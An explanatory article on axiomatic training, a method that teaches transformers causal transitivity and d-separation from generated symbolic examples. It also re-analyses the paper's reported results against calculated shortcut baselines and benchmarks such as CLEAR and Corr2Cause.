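# Axiomatic Training: Amit Sharma and Colleagues on Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning

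## How a causal rule is turned into training data

Axiomatic training is a method for teaching a language model a rule of reasoning. Researchers write a program that generates many short symbolic examples of the rule, each with its correct answer, and train a model on them. They then test whether the model can apply the rule to cases larger or more complex than any in the training data. Aniket Vashishtha, Amit Sharma and three co-authors at Microsoft Research India, MIT and IIT Hyderabad proposed the method in July 2024. They take their rules from the theory of cause and effect. The first rule is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots.

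Older methods give a machine-learning system causal knowledge by building a causal rule into its architecture or training penalties, or by letting it infer causal relations from measured data. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, asked whether a model could instead learn the rule from written demonstrations. If so, the same model could be applied to any problem that someone can write down as causes and effects.

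### Where the idea came from

Sharma had already worked on causal reasoning in language models. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Sharma and Chenhao Tan, examined what these models know about real-world causes and suggested that this knowledge could be a starting point for causal analysis.

Other researchers doubted that this was reasoning at all. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models cannot be causal, and conjectured that the models answer correctly by repeating causal facts from their training text. For example, a person can learn that higher altitude causes lower temperature by collecting measurements from cities and mountain ranges and inferring which way the effect runs, or by reading it on Wikipedia. In this view, language models learn from reading, on an enormous scale, and pick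 up false statements along with true ones, which would explain why they are right on some causal questions and wrong on others. The researchers' own experiments favoured this conjecture.

The conjecture rests on a theorem that purely observational data cannot settle causal questions without added causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues point out that a text can state those assumptions, and axiomatic training deliberately makes use of this. Every training example states which variable causes which. The variables have random names such as "Mhb" and "iqB", so memorised facts cannot explain a model's success, though it might still find some shortcut in the way the examples are written.

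The other relevant precedent, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is more encouraging. It trained an agent purely by imitation of an expert that first experimented on each of five variables, then used the results to maximize a chosen one. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, acting on D was the best way to raise E, and the agent still earned close to the maximum reward. So passive data can teach a causal strategy that works on new causal structures, provided the agent can run experiments at test time. The model in axiomatic training runs no experiments. Each question includes all the causal relations, and the model has to work out what follows from them, which is a narrower task than discovering causes.

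Vashishtha and colleagues presented the paper in 2024 at a workshop on language models and cognition at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. A talk at a NeurIPS workshop later that year, *Teaching causal reasoning to language models*, also covered a second rule, d-separation, which is a way to tell from a causal graph which variables are independent of each other. In 2025 Vashishtha and colleagues took the work to an ICLR workshop on reasoning and planning. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2025), a group of seven that now included Atharva Pandey and Kabir Ahuja, then published it under the same title in the main ICML proceedings. An October 2025 revision (the 2025 version) includes the second rule and a fine-tuned Llama model, and many of its numbers differ from those in the July 2024 preprint (the 2024 version).

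In their ICML lay summary of *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Sharma and his colleagues suggest that enough clear demonstrations of any causal axiom could "cheaply equip" an AI system with "robust causal-reasoning skills".

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An arrow represents what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Sadeghi and Soo (2023), in *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions*, illustrate this with smoking and the colour of people's teeth, which are correlated. Forcing someone to smoke would change the colour of their teeth, but whitening their teeth would not affect their smoking, so the arrow runs from smoking to tooth colour.

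Stepping in like this is called an intervention, and setting X to the value x is usually written $do(X=x)$. As Bonet (2001) explains in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, each variable in a causal model has an equation that computes its value from other variables. The operation $do(X=x)$ replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This is why $P(y \mid do(X=x))$, the probability of y after setting X to x, can differ from $P(y \mid X=x)$, the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x. For example, people with white teeth smoke less on average, but whitening people's teeth doesn't make them quit smoking.

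Three variables in a row can form a chain (X → Y → Z), a fork (X ← Y → Z) or a collider (X → Y ← Z). In a fork or a collider, a list of causal statements connects X and Z, but there is no causal path between them, so neither causes the other.

### The transitivity axiom

Vashishtha and colleagues take their rule from a formal system that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1997. Bonet describes the kind of question the system deals with: "Given that (variable) Z is fixed, would changing X alter Y?" The basic notion is a negative one, causal irrelevance. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z, in symbols $X \nrightarrow Y \mid Z$, when

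$$P(y \mid z, do(X=x)) = P(y \mid z, do(X=x'))$$

for all values $x, x', y$ and $z$. In words: once Z is fixed, no intervention on X changes the probabilities for Y.

The transitivity axiom, in the form that Vashishtha and colleagues use, reads

$$(X \nrightarrow Y \mid Z) \Rightarrow (A \nrightarrow Y \mid Z) \lor (X \nrightarrow A \mid Z)$$

for every variable A other than X, Y and Z. If X makes no difference to Y, then no third variable can pass an influence along from X to Y. Either A makes no difference to Y, or X makes no difference to A.

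This is the familiar rule seen from behind. "If p then q" is equivalent to "if not q then not p", and applying that to the axiom gives its contrapositive: whenever there is some A such that

$$(X \rightarrow A \mid Z) \land (A \rightarrow Y \mid Z),$$

it follows that $X \rightarrow Y \mid Z$. The arrow here means "makes some difference to", whether directly or through other variables. The two relations involving A become the premise of a training example, and the conclusion becomes its hypothesis. The authors keep Z empty throughout their transitivity experiments, so the conditions after the bar drop out and the rule is back to "if X causes A and A causes Y, then X causes Y".

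The rule's main assumption is stability, which requires every irrelevance in the model to hold for all the probability distributions that the model allows. This excludes irrelevances that arise by coincidence. For example, if A always equals X, and Y equals A minus X, then X affects A and A affects Y, but Y stays at zero whatever X does because the two influences of X on Y cancel exactly. This irrelevance is not stable, because X would affect Y if either coefficient changed slightly. Bonet, who does not assume stability, lists only a weaker version of transitivity among the axioms. Sadeghi and Soo adopt the transitivity of cause as one of their central assumptions. Vashishtha and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that no unlisted variable influences two of the listed ones.

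Under the stability assumption, Galles and Pearl's axioms for irrelevance correspond exactly to facts about paths in the causal graph. When Z is empty, the answer to "does X cause Y?" is Yes if following the arrows forwards can lead from X to Y, and No otherwise. A short program can check this without handling any probabilities, so it is easy to produce labelled examples by the hundred thousand. It also means that the model's task is to find paths in a graph, and that all the specifically causal content is in the assumptions that turned interventions into paths.

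### From graph to text

Each example has three parts: a premise that states the arrows, a hypothesis in the form of a question, and a label, Yes or No. Take the graph X1 → X2 → X3. The program writes one sentence per arrow and adds a question:

- "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3?" Yes.
- "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X3 cause X1?" No.

The first question takes one application of the axiom, with X2 in the role of A. Longer chains can take more. Getting from X1 to X6 in a chain of six takes four applications. The first derives that X1 causes X3, the second uses this result to derive that X1 causes X4, and so on. The questions for each chain cover all pairs of variables. A chain of six has 15 pairs. Five are neighbours whose arrows are given in the premise, so only the other ten need the axiom.

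A hypothesis gets the label Yes if the premise states it or if it follows from the premise by one or more applications of the transitivity axiom, and No otherwise. Transitivity can never show that X does not cause Y, so a No is correct only if the premise is assumed to list every arrow in the causal graph. In the premise, "causes" means a direct arrow, while in the question it means any path, direct or indirect.

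The same template can hold other rules. Vashishtha and colleagues give an example where the premise contains statistical statements instead of arrows, namely that A and B are independent but each is correlated with C. The question is whether A causes C, and the label is Yes because a collider at C produces this pattern.

For transitivity, Sharma and his colleagues generated about 175,000 examples, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers so that a model that guesses scores 50%. The causal chains in these examples have three to six variables, each with a random name of one to three letters or digits. One training example reads "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G. Does G cause iqB?", with the label No.

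The chains come in two types. In a forward chain, all arrows point the same way and the sentences follow them from first cause to last effect. A randomly flipped chain starts as a forward chain, and each arrow is then reversed with probability one half. This creates forks and colliders, such as the collider "X causes Y. Z causes Y." The sentences still follow the chain from one end to the other, but the causal direction can change at every step. Sharma and colleagues used these chains to build three training sets of roughly the same total size.

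| Training set | Forward chains | Randomly flipped chains |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-only set ("OCC") | about 175,000 | none |
| Mixed set "TS1" | 101,000 | 73,000 |
| Mixed set "TS2" | 132,000 | 42,000 |

Flipped chains prevent a model from relying only on the order in which the premise names the variables. In a forward chain, every pair of variables has a causal path in one direction, so the answer is No only when the question asks about the opposite direction. If the training set contained only forward chains, a model could answer every question in it by checking which of the two variables the premise names first, without tracing a path.

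A training set with many randomly flipped chains gives the model less practice on long paths, because a path of $l$ arrows in a given direction survives flipping with probability $0.5^l$, or about 3% for the five arrows of a six-variable chain. TS1 and TS2 balance flipped chains against long paths differently. Flipping also occasionally reverses a whole chain, and TS1 contains around 12,000 of these complete reversals. Vashishtha and colleagues removed them and retrained the model from scratch for the test on reversed chains, because that test was meant to use a structure the model had never seen.

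### The model and its training

Sharma and his colleagues trained a transformer from random weights instead of further training an existing language model. An existing model has already been trained on much of the internet, very likely including textbooks on causality and perhaps the test questions, so nobody could tell what it had learned from the new examples. Whatever the new model has learned about the word "causes" comes from the 175,000 examples.

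The model follows the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and is small by current standards, with 67 million parameters, 12 layers, 8 attention heads and internal vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 69 tokens, the units in which a model reads text. Variable names enter one character at a time, while words such as "causes", "Does", "Yes" and "No" are single tokens. Splitting names into characters lets the model process names that were not in its training data, including the longer ones in the tests. The vocabulary is too small for ordinary English questions, so Sharma and his colleagues later fine-tuned a Llama model for tests in ordinary language.

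Training ran for 100 passes through the data. Language models normally learn by predicting every next token in a text. Here the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, depends on the answer alone:

$$-\log P(\text{label} \mid \text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$$

averaged over the training set. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). At 0.5, a pure guess, it is about 0.69. Vashishtha and colleagues report that a preliminary comparison favoured this loss over next-token prediction, and do not go into why. A plausible reason is that the names in a premise are random, so any effort the model puts into predicting them is wasted.

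The last design choice concerns word order. "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" consist of the same tokens, and a transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, does not by itself register where a token stands. Positional encodings supply this information, and the authors compared several:

- Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token, a different pattern for each position.
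- Learnable encoding gives each position its own vector and adjusts it during training. Positions beyond the end of the longest training example keep their random starting values.
- No positional encoding (NoPE) leaves the information out. Some sense of order survives even so, because a model of the GPT type processes each token with access only to the tokens before it.
- Rotary encoding (RoPE), which the authors added in the 2025 version, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are.

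The choice of positional encoding matters because Vashishtha and colleagues test the model on longer chains than those in its training data. A chain of six variables takes five sentences, while the longest test chains, with 15 variables, take 14. Most of such a premise lies at positions that never occurred in training. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found that absolute encodings, such as sinusoidal ones, tend to fail on longer inputs and that removing positional encodings altogether can help.

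## What the small transformer learned about chains of causes

Vashishtha and colleagues tested their models on questions that differ from the training data in five ways: longer chains, chains with every arrow reversed, sentences in random order, longer variable names, and graphs with branches. Half the correct answers in each test set are Yes and half are No, so guessing scores 0.50. Scores without a date are from the 2025 version.

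For comparison, Sharma and his colleagues put the same questions to three language models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Even Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the small transformer. They told the models to answer only Yes or No, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. That probably lowered their scores on long chains, and the results are a poor guide to newer models. In a second round, the researchers added eight solved examples to the prompt. Except where noted, the language model scores below are from the first round.

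### Longer chains

The test chains have seven to 15 variables, compared with three to six in training, and are either forward chains or randomly flipped ones.

| Model | Forward, 7 variables | Forward, 10 | Forward, 15 | Flipped, 7 | Flipped, 10 | Flipped, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS2, no positional encoding | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| TS2, RoPE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
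| Forward-only, no positional encoding | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

On chains with one more variable than in training, the two TS2 models do about as well as GPT-4. Their accuracy falls faster than GPT-4's as the chains get longer. At 15 variables, Phi-3 equals or beats both TS2 models on both types of chain.

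The forward-only model scores 0.87 on forward chains of 15 variables, almost as high as GPT-4 and higher than any model trained on a mixed set, but it does little better than guessing on flipped chains.

### The order-of-mention rule

A model would produce this pattern if it treated whichever variable the premise names first as the cause, which is the shortcut that flipped chains were meant to prevent. This shortcut always gives the right answer on forward chains, however long they are, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model has learned transitivity.

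Reversed chains can separate the two explanations, because transitivity works on them and the shortcut mostly fails. The paper does not calculate what the shortcut would score, but this is easy to do. A reversed chain of four variables reads "X2 causes X1. X3 causes X2. X4 causes X3." The names first appear in the order X2, X1, X3, X4, while the true causal order is X4, X3, X2, X1. Of the six pairs, the shortcut gets only X2 and X1 right. The same holds at any length: only the pair in the first sentence comes out right. A chain of $n$ variables has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so if the questions cover all pairs evenly, the shortcut scores

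$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

which is 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and 1/15 for three, four, five and six variables.

| Variables in reversed chain | Order-of-mention rule (calculated) | Forward-only, no positional encoding, 2024 | The same, 2025 | TS2, RoPE, 2025 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
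| 6 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The 2024 scores match the shortcut almost exactly. The 2025 scores match it less closely, but a score of 0.13 on Yes/No questions is far enough below chance to show that the model was consistently applying a rule that is wrong for these chains. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the training data. That explanation is correct but incomplete, and the calculation suggests that the model learned the shortcut instead.

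Much larger models can pick up the same shortcut. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on statements about which of two fictional events came first. They tested whether it inferred that the earlier event caused the later one. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, the model chose this answer 93% of the time if the test sentence used the same order, and 2% of the time if it used the opposite order. When the training sentences always named the later event first, the figures were 100% and 0%. So the model relied on the order of the names rather than the words "preceded" and "followed". *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports a related weakness in existing language models, which do well on stories told in causal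 order and worse on others.

### How flipped chains remove the shortcut

The order-of-mention rule is right only about half the time on randomly flipped chains, so a model has to learn something else to do well in training. The rule also can't represent a fork or a collider, because it always makes one of the two outer variables a cause of the other.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) helps explain why this matters. Roy and Saparov trained transformers to judge whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. Their models had to learn a fixed graph from labelled pairs, whereas in axiomatic training the graph is in the prompt. A single forward chain is easy because the model can in effect number the points in order and compare two numbers. This doesn't work for several separate chains, since points on different chains have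 no path in either direction. The transformers struggled when there were many such chains. The forks and colliders in a flipped chain also create pairs with no path in either direction, so no single ranking of the variables can answer every question about it.

Training on flipped chains helped. On reversed chains of six variables, all models trained on TS1 or TS2 score between 0.91 and 0.98, whatever their positional encoding. GPT-4 scores 0.92, or 0.99 with solved examples. Gemini Pro scores only 0.62, or 0.71 with examples, and Phi-3 only 0.69, or 0.75 with examples.

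For this test, Vashishtha and colleagues had removed from TS1 every premise that was a completely reversed chain. The models had still practised on reversed stretches, because flipped chains such as W ← X ← Y → Z, which contains the reversed chain W ← X ← Y, stayed in the training data.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar remedy. Rewording just 10% of their training data to vary the order of the names reduced the model's reliance on that order. But the model then used another shortcut, inferring that X causes Y merely because X happened before Y.

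The best amount of flipping is less clear. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that TS2, which has fewer flipped chains, gives higher accuracy than TS1, and suggest that too much flipping leaves too few long paths to learn from. The 2024 results on long forward chains fit this conclusion. At 15 variables, the models without positional encoding scored 0.85 with TS2 and 0.68 with TS1. The 2025 text keeps the conclusion, but its tables no longer support it. The same comparison gives 0.66 for TS2 and 0.70 for TS1, and with RoPE both sets give 0.78.

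Training data that is too hard can also push a model towards a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to find which points are connected in random graphs whose links have no direction. The models made almost no mistakes on new graphs of the same kind, but when tested on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, they got almost none entirely right.

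Lack of capacity doesn't explain this failure. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle paths of up to $3^L$ links, and the longest path in these chains has nine, the limit for two layers. But many training graphs had longer paths, which the model couldn't trace, so training rewarded a cruder method that predicts two points are connected if both have many links. When the researchers limited training to graphs within the model's capacity, it learned the general method. The forward-only set in axiomatic training led to a shortcut for the opposite reason, because its examples were easy enough for the shortcut to solve them all.

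### Few flipped chains contain long paths

Flipping arrows makes long paths rare in both the training and test chains, since $l$ consecutive arrows all point in a given direction with probability $0.5^l$. In the 2024 version, Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that this is why every positional encoding seemed to work on flipped chains. They don't calculate how it affects the test.

In a chain of 15 variables, $15-l$ pairs are $l$ arrows apart. Such a pair is connected if all the arrows between the two variables point forwards, or if they all point backwards. The expected number of connected pairs at distance $l$ is therefore

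$$2(15-l)\times 0.5^l$$

For neighbours ($l=1$) this gives 14, and the sum over all distances is 26. So if the test samples connected pairs evenly, about 54% of the questions whose answer is Yes are about a single arrow that the premise states. Another 44% need two to five arrows, as in training, and only about 2% need more than five.

A model could therefore do fairly well without using transitivity. It could answer Yes only when the premise contains the exact statement "X causes Y". On a balanced test with 15 variables, this lookup rule would get every No and 54% of the Yes answers right, for a score of 0.77. The TS2 models score 0.71 with RoPE and 0.73 without positional encoding. With seven variables, the lookup rule would score 0.80, while the TS2 models score 0.97 and 0.93, respectively. The models evidently combine arrows on chains close to the training size, but their scores on the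 longest chains are not evidence that they do so there.

In a forward chain of 15 variables, 45 of the 105 pairs are more than five arrows apart. But the order-of-mention rule is always right on forward chains, so neither of the two length tests requires a model to trace a long path.

### Shuffled sentences

The next test combines flipped chains with randomly ordered sentences, for three to nine variables. One premise is "LKk causes 5Ov. Kk causes L0. L0 causes KWO. 5Ov causes c." The sentences no longer follow the order of the chain, so the model has to find the one that continues it. The table's last column gives the lookup rule's calculated score, again for a balanced test that samples connected pairs evenly.

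| Variables | TS2, RoPE | TS2, no positional encoding | Forward-only, RoPE | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Phi-3 | Lookup rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
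| 8 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

TS2 with RoPE beats both Gemini Pro and Phi-3 at almost every size, as the 2025 version emphasises. Those two models are weak baselines, since Gemini Pro never beats the lookup rule and Phi-3 does so only once, by 0.01. The lookup rule is a more informative comparison. TS2 with RoPE is clearly ahead of it up to six variables, the largest size in training, but has no advantage left by eight. GPT-4 stays well ahead at seven to nine variables. This doesn't prove that the small model uses lookup on larger chains, because it could reach the same score by making different mistakes.

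### Graphs with branches

In a chain, each variable has at most two neighbours. Vashishtha and colleagues regard branched graphs, where a variable can have many causes and many effects, as the hardest test. They measure a graph's complexity by its branching factor, the number of arrows divided by the number of variables. This is at most 0.83 in the training chains and 1.4 or 2 in the randomly generated test graphs.

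At a branching factor of 1.4, the score of TS2 with RoPE falls from 0.88 with 5 variables to 0.79 with 8, 0.72 with 10 and 0.68 with 12. GPT-4 falls from 0.95 to 0.86 over the same range, or from 0.97 to 0.93 when given solved examples. Gemini Pro falls from 0.74 to 0.71 and Phi-3 from 0.83 to 0.80, so both score higher than TS2 with RoPE on the largest graphs.

The smallest graphs need very little transitivity. One of the paper's examples has five variables and seven arrows:

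- w3 causes ROv and tQC.
- H causes ROv and tQC.
- b causes ROv, w3 and H.

Eight of the ten pairs in this graph are connected. The premise states seven of those connections directly, and the eighth, from b to tQC, takes two steps. At a branching factor of 2, a graph with five variables has ten arrows, one for each pair, so each question can be answered from a single sentence in the premise. GPT-4 scores 0.98 on these graphs and TS2 with RoPE scores 0.81. Because these questions don't require linking arrows together, the small model's errors probably come from trouble finding the right sentence in a premise that isn't laid out like a chain.

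### Longer names and the choice of positional encoding

RoPE gives the best results for TS2 on long forward chains, reversed chains, shuffled sentences and most branched graphs. Sinusoidal encoding does badly on several of these, scoring 0.56 on forward chains of 15 variables and 0.52 on branched graphs of 12.

TS2 with RoPE solves forward chains of three variables almost perfectly when variable names have one to three characters. When the names have eight to ten characters, as in "FDAH26mV7 causes 7tzaIHjlY", it scores 0.51, no better than guessing. TS2 without positional encoding scores 1.00 on the same long-named chains, though it drops to 0.69 when they have nine variables. GPT-4 scores 1.00 at every size.

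This is probably because each character of a name is a separate token, and RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. A longer chain adds sentences but leaves the distances within each sentence unchanged, while longer names change those distances everywhere. A model that had learned the general rule would not be affected by variable names. With nine variables and long names, the best small model is the forward-only one without positional encoding, which scores 0.93. This test uses only forward chains, so the order-of-mention rule is enough to solve it.

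### Changes between the 2024 and 2025 versions

The 2024 version of the paper named TS2 without positional encoding as the best model. That model's scores on long forward chains have changed the most since then, falling from 0.95 to 0.70 at 12 variables and from 0.85 to 0.66 at 15. Its score on flipped chains of 15 variables fell less, from 0.78 to 0.73.

In the 2025 version, the appendix table has the new numbers, but the appendix text still has 0.85 and 0.78. That text also still describes this model as equal to or better than GPT-4 on chains of seven to 12 variables, although in the table the model scores 0.70 on forward chains of 12 and GPT-4 scores 0.92. The main text still has 0.94 for reversed chains of six variables, but the new table has 0.91.

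In the ICML proceedings abstract, Vashishtha and colleagues describe the small model as on par with GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Phi-3, or even better. The 2025 scores of TS2 with RoPE support this in comparison with GPT-4 without solved examples for reversed chains of up to six variables, chains of seven or eight, and shuffled premises of up to six. GPT-4 scores higher on larger shuffled chains and on branched graphs of every size.

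## The d-separation rule and the fine-tuning of Llama

Transitivity answers questions about what causes what. The second rule in the 2025 version, d-separation, answers questions about information: if someone already knows the values of certain variables, would learning X tell them anything more about Z? The answer depends on the paths between X and Z in the causal graph. A path here is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Each variable in the middle of a path belongs to one of three patterns:

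- **Chain (X → Y → Z).** X carries information about Z only by way of Y, so knowing Y blocks the path.
- **Fork (X ← Y → Z).** X and Z share the cause Y. Knowing Y blocks this path too.
- **Collider (X → Y ← Z).** This path starts out blocked. Knowing Y, or any effect of Y, opens it.

Colliders are the least intuitive case. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and normally knowing about one doesn't help you predict the other. But if the car won't start and the battery is fine, the tank is probably empty.

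Two variables are d-separated by a set of known variables if every path between them is blocked. They are then statistically independent, given the known variables.

One test question from Vashishtha and colleagues has ten variables and 14 arrows. It asks whether t and yUa are d-separated given faG. These arrows matter most:

- t causes a, OP and wT, which have no effects of their own.
- faG causes t and Z, and Z causes yUa.
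- pK causes OP and yUa.

Any path from t through a, OP or wT leaves that variable against an arrow, which makes the variable a collider. Its value is unknown, so the path is blocked. Every other path from t goes through faG, which is always the middle of a chain or fork there, so knowing faG blocks those paths. The answer is therefore Yes.

If faG were unknown, the path t ← faG → Z → yUa would be open and the answer would be No. It would also be No if both faG and OP were known, because knowing OP opens t → OP ← pK → yUa. Knowing another variable can therefore connect two variables as well as separate them.

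### Training on chains, testing on branched graphs

The training premises are the same chains of three to six variables as in TS2. For each chain, the program lists pairs of variables with possible sets of known variables. The training set is a random sample of 175,000 of these questions.

These chains leave out two parts of the rule that branched graphs can require. A chain has only one path between any two variables, so the model never has to check several. A collider in a chain has no effects, because both its neighbours point into it, so the chains include no cases where conditioning on a collider's effect opens a path.

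Vashishtha and colleagues trained the small transformer from scratch on this data and also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training ran for 4,102 steps of 128 examples each, or about three passes through the data.

| Model | Flipped chains, 7 variables | 10 | 12 | 14 | Branched graphs, 5 variables | 8 | 10 | 12 |
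|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Small model, RoPE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Small model, no positional encoding | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

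The branched graphs have a branching factor of 1.4. GPT-4 did well on transitivity questions about such graphs, but its accuracy on d-separation questions is close to chance.

As with transitivity, a useful comparison is a simple lookup rule that answers No when the premise states an arrow between the two variables and Yes otherwise. Suppose every set of other variables is equally likely to be known. Each variable between the two then blocks the path with probability one half, because a collider blocks it when unknown and any other variable blocks it when known. Most pairs that are not d-separated are therefore neighbours, so the rule would score 0.80 on a balanced test with seven variables and 0.77 with 14.

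Fine-tuned Llama and the small models clearly beat this baseline on chains of seven to ten variables, so they have learned more than lookup. At 14 variables, all of them fall below it.

On branched graphs with ten or more variables, the small models barely do better than guessing. Fine-tuned Llama clearly outperforms the version without fine-tuning at every graph size, which is the best evidence in the paper that fine-tuning on simple chains carries over to more complex graphs. Llama may do better than the small models because its pretraining data probably included text about d-separation.

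Vashishtha and colleagues rank RoPE as the best positional encoding for this task, with no encoding a close second. But in their tables, the model without positional encoding has the lowest average of the four models on both tests.

### CLEAR: a gain of three to five questions

Only Llama was tested on the published benchmarks, which are in ordinary English. The first, *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), has 2,808 questions about graphs with four to nine variables. The questions cover 20 tasks, from counting variables to deciding whether data can reveal a causal effect. GPT-4 got 60.5% right overall, while the five other models got around 40%.

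One multiple-choice question gives the arrows C → V, P → V, C → Z, Z → P and Z → V, and asks which set d-separates C and P. The answer is Z alone. Conditioning on Z blocks the path C → Z → P, but also conditioning on V would open the path C → V ← P.

On Yes/No questions about d-separation, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 60% to 70%, compared with 63% for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy from 33% to 50%, compared with 37% for GPT-4. The second gain is notable because the training data contained only Yes/No questions. The paper's introduction gives the first gain as 30% to 70%, which would put the original Llama far below guessing, but the results table gives the starting accuracy as 60%.

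These percentages come from very few questions. Chen and colleagues list 120 questions on d-separation, of which 30 are Yes/No and 30 are multiple choice. So Llama went from 18 to 21 correct answers on the Yes/No questions and from 10 to 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

The gains may be real, but CLEAR is too small to establish them. Even if fine-tuning corrected three answers and introduced no new errors, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Five changes would do so about 6% of the time.

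In the other 60 questions, the model has to find a separating set itself, and Vashishtha and colleagues report no results on them. Chen and colleagues found that models do worse on this type of question and warned that testing only the easier types can overstate a model's understanding.

### Corr2Cause and its base rate

The second benchmark, Corr2Cause, comes from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023). Its premises state which variables correlate and which are independent, but give no arrows, so the model has to work out what the causal graph could be.

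The earlier example with statistical statements is of this kind. A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. The answer to "Does A directly cause C?" is Yes, because A and B would correlate if C were the middle of a chain or fork.

Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is known. Then the graph could be a chain in either direction or a fork. A directly causes C in only one of these three graphs, so the answer is No. The answer is Yes only if the hypothesis holds in every graph that fits the premise, which is rare. Only three of the benchmark's 90 three-variable items have the answer Yes, and all three are about the collider.

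When one answer is rare, accuracy can mislead, so Jin and colleagues mainly report F1. Precision $P$ is the share of a model's Yes answers that are correct. Recall $R$ is the share of the true Yes items that the model finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Vashishtha and colleagues don't give the share of Yes items, but their results imply it. Call this share $\pi$. A model misses $\pi(1-R)$ of all items and wrongly answers Yes on $\pi R(1/P-1)$. Together these are all its errors, so

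$$\pi = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-2R+R/P}$$

For Llama after transitivity training, this gives 0.30/1.90, or about 16%. Always answering No would then be about 84% accurate, and always answering Yes would have an F1 of about 0.27. These figures closely match those in the benchmark paper, where the "always No" baseline is 84.8% accurate and GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model that answered Yes to everything, had an F1 of 0.26.

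| Model or rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Llama after d-separation training | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Llama after transitivity training | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Always Yes | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Yes to every collider question, otherwise No (calculated) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

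Before fine-tuning, Llama's Yes answers were no more reliable than random ones. Training on d-separation barely changed this, and the model still scored below a baseline that always answers Yes. Training on transitivity doubled Llama's F1, and it then outperformed GPT-4.

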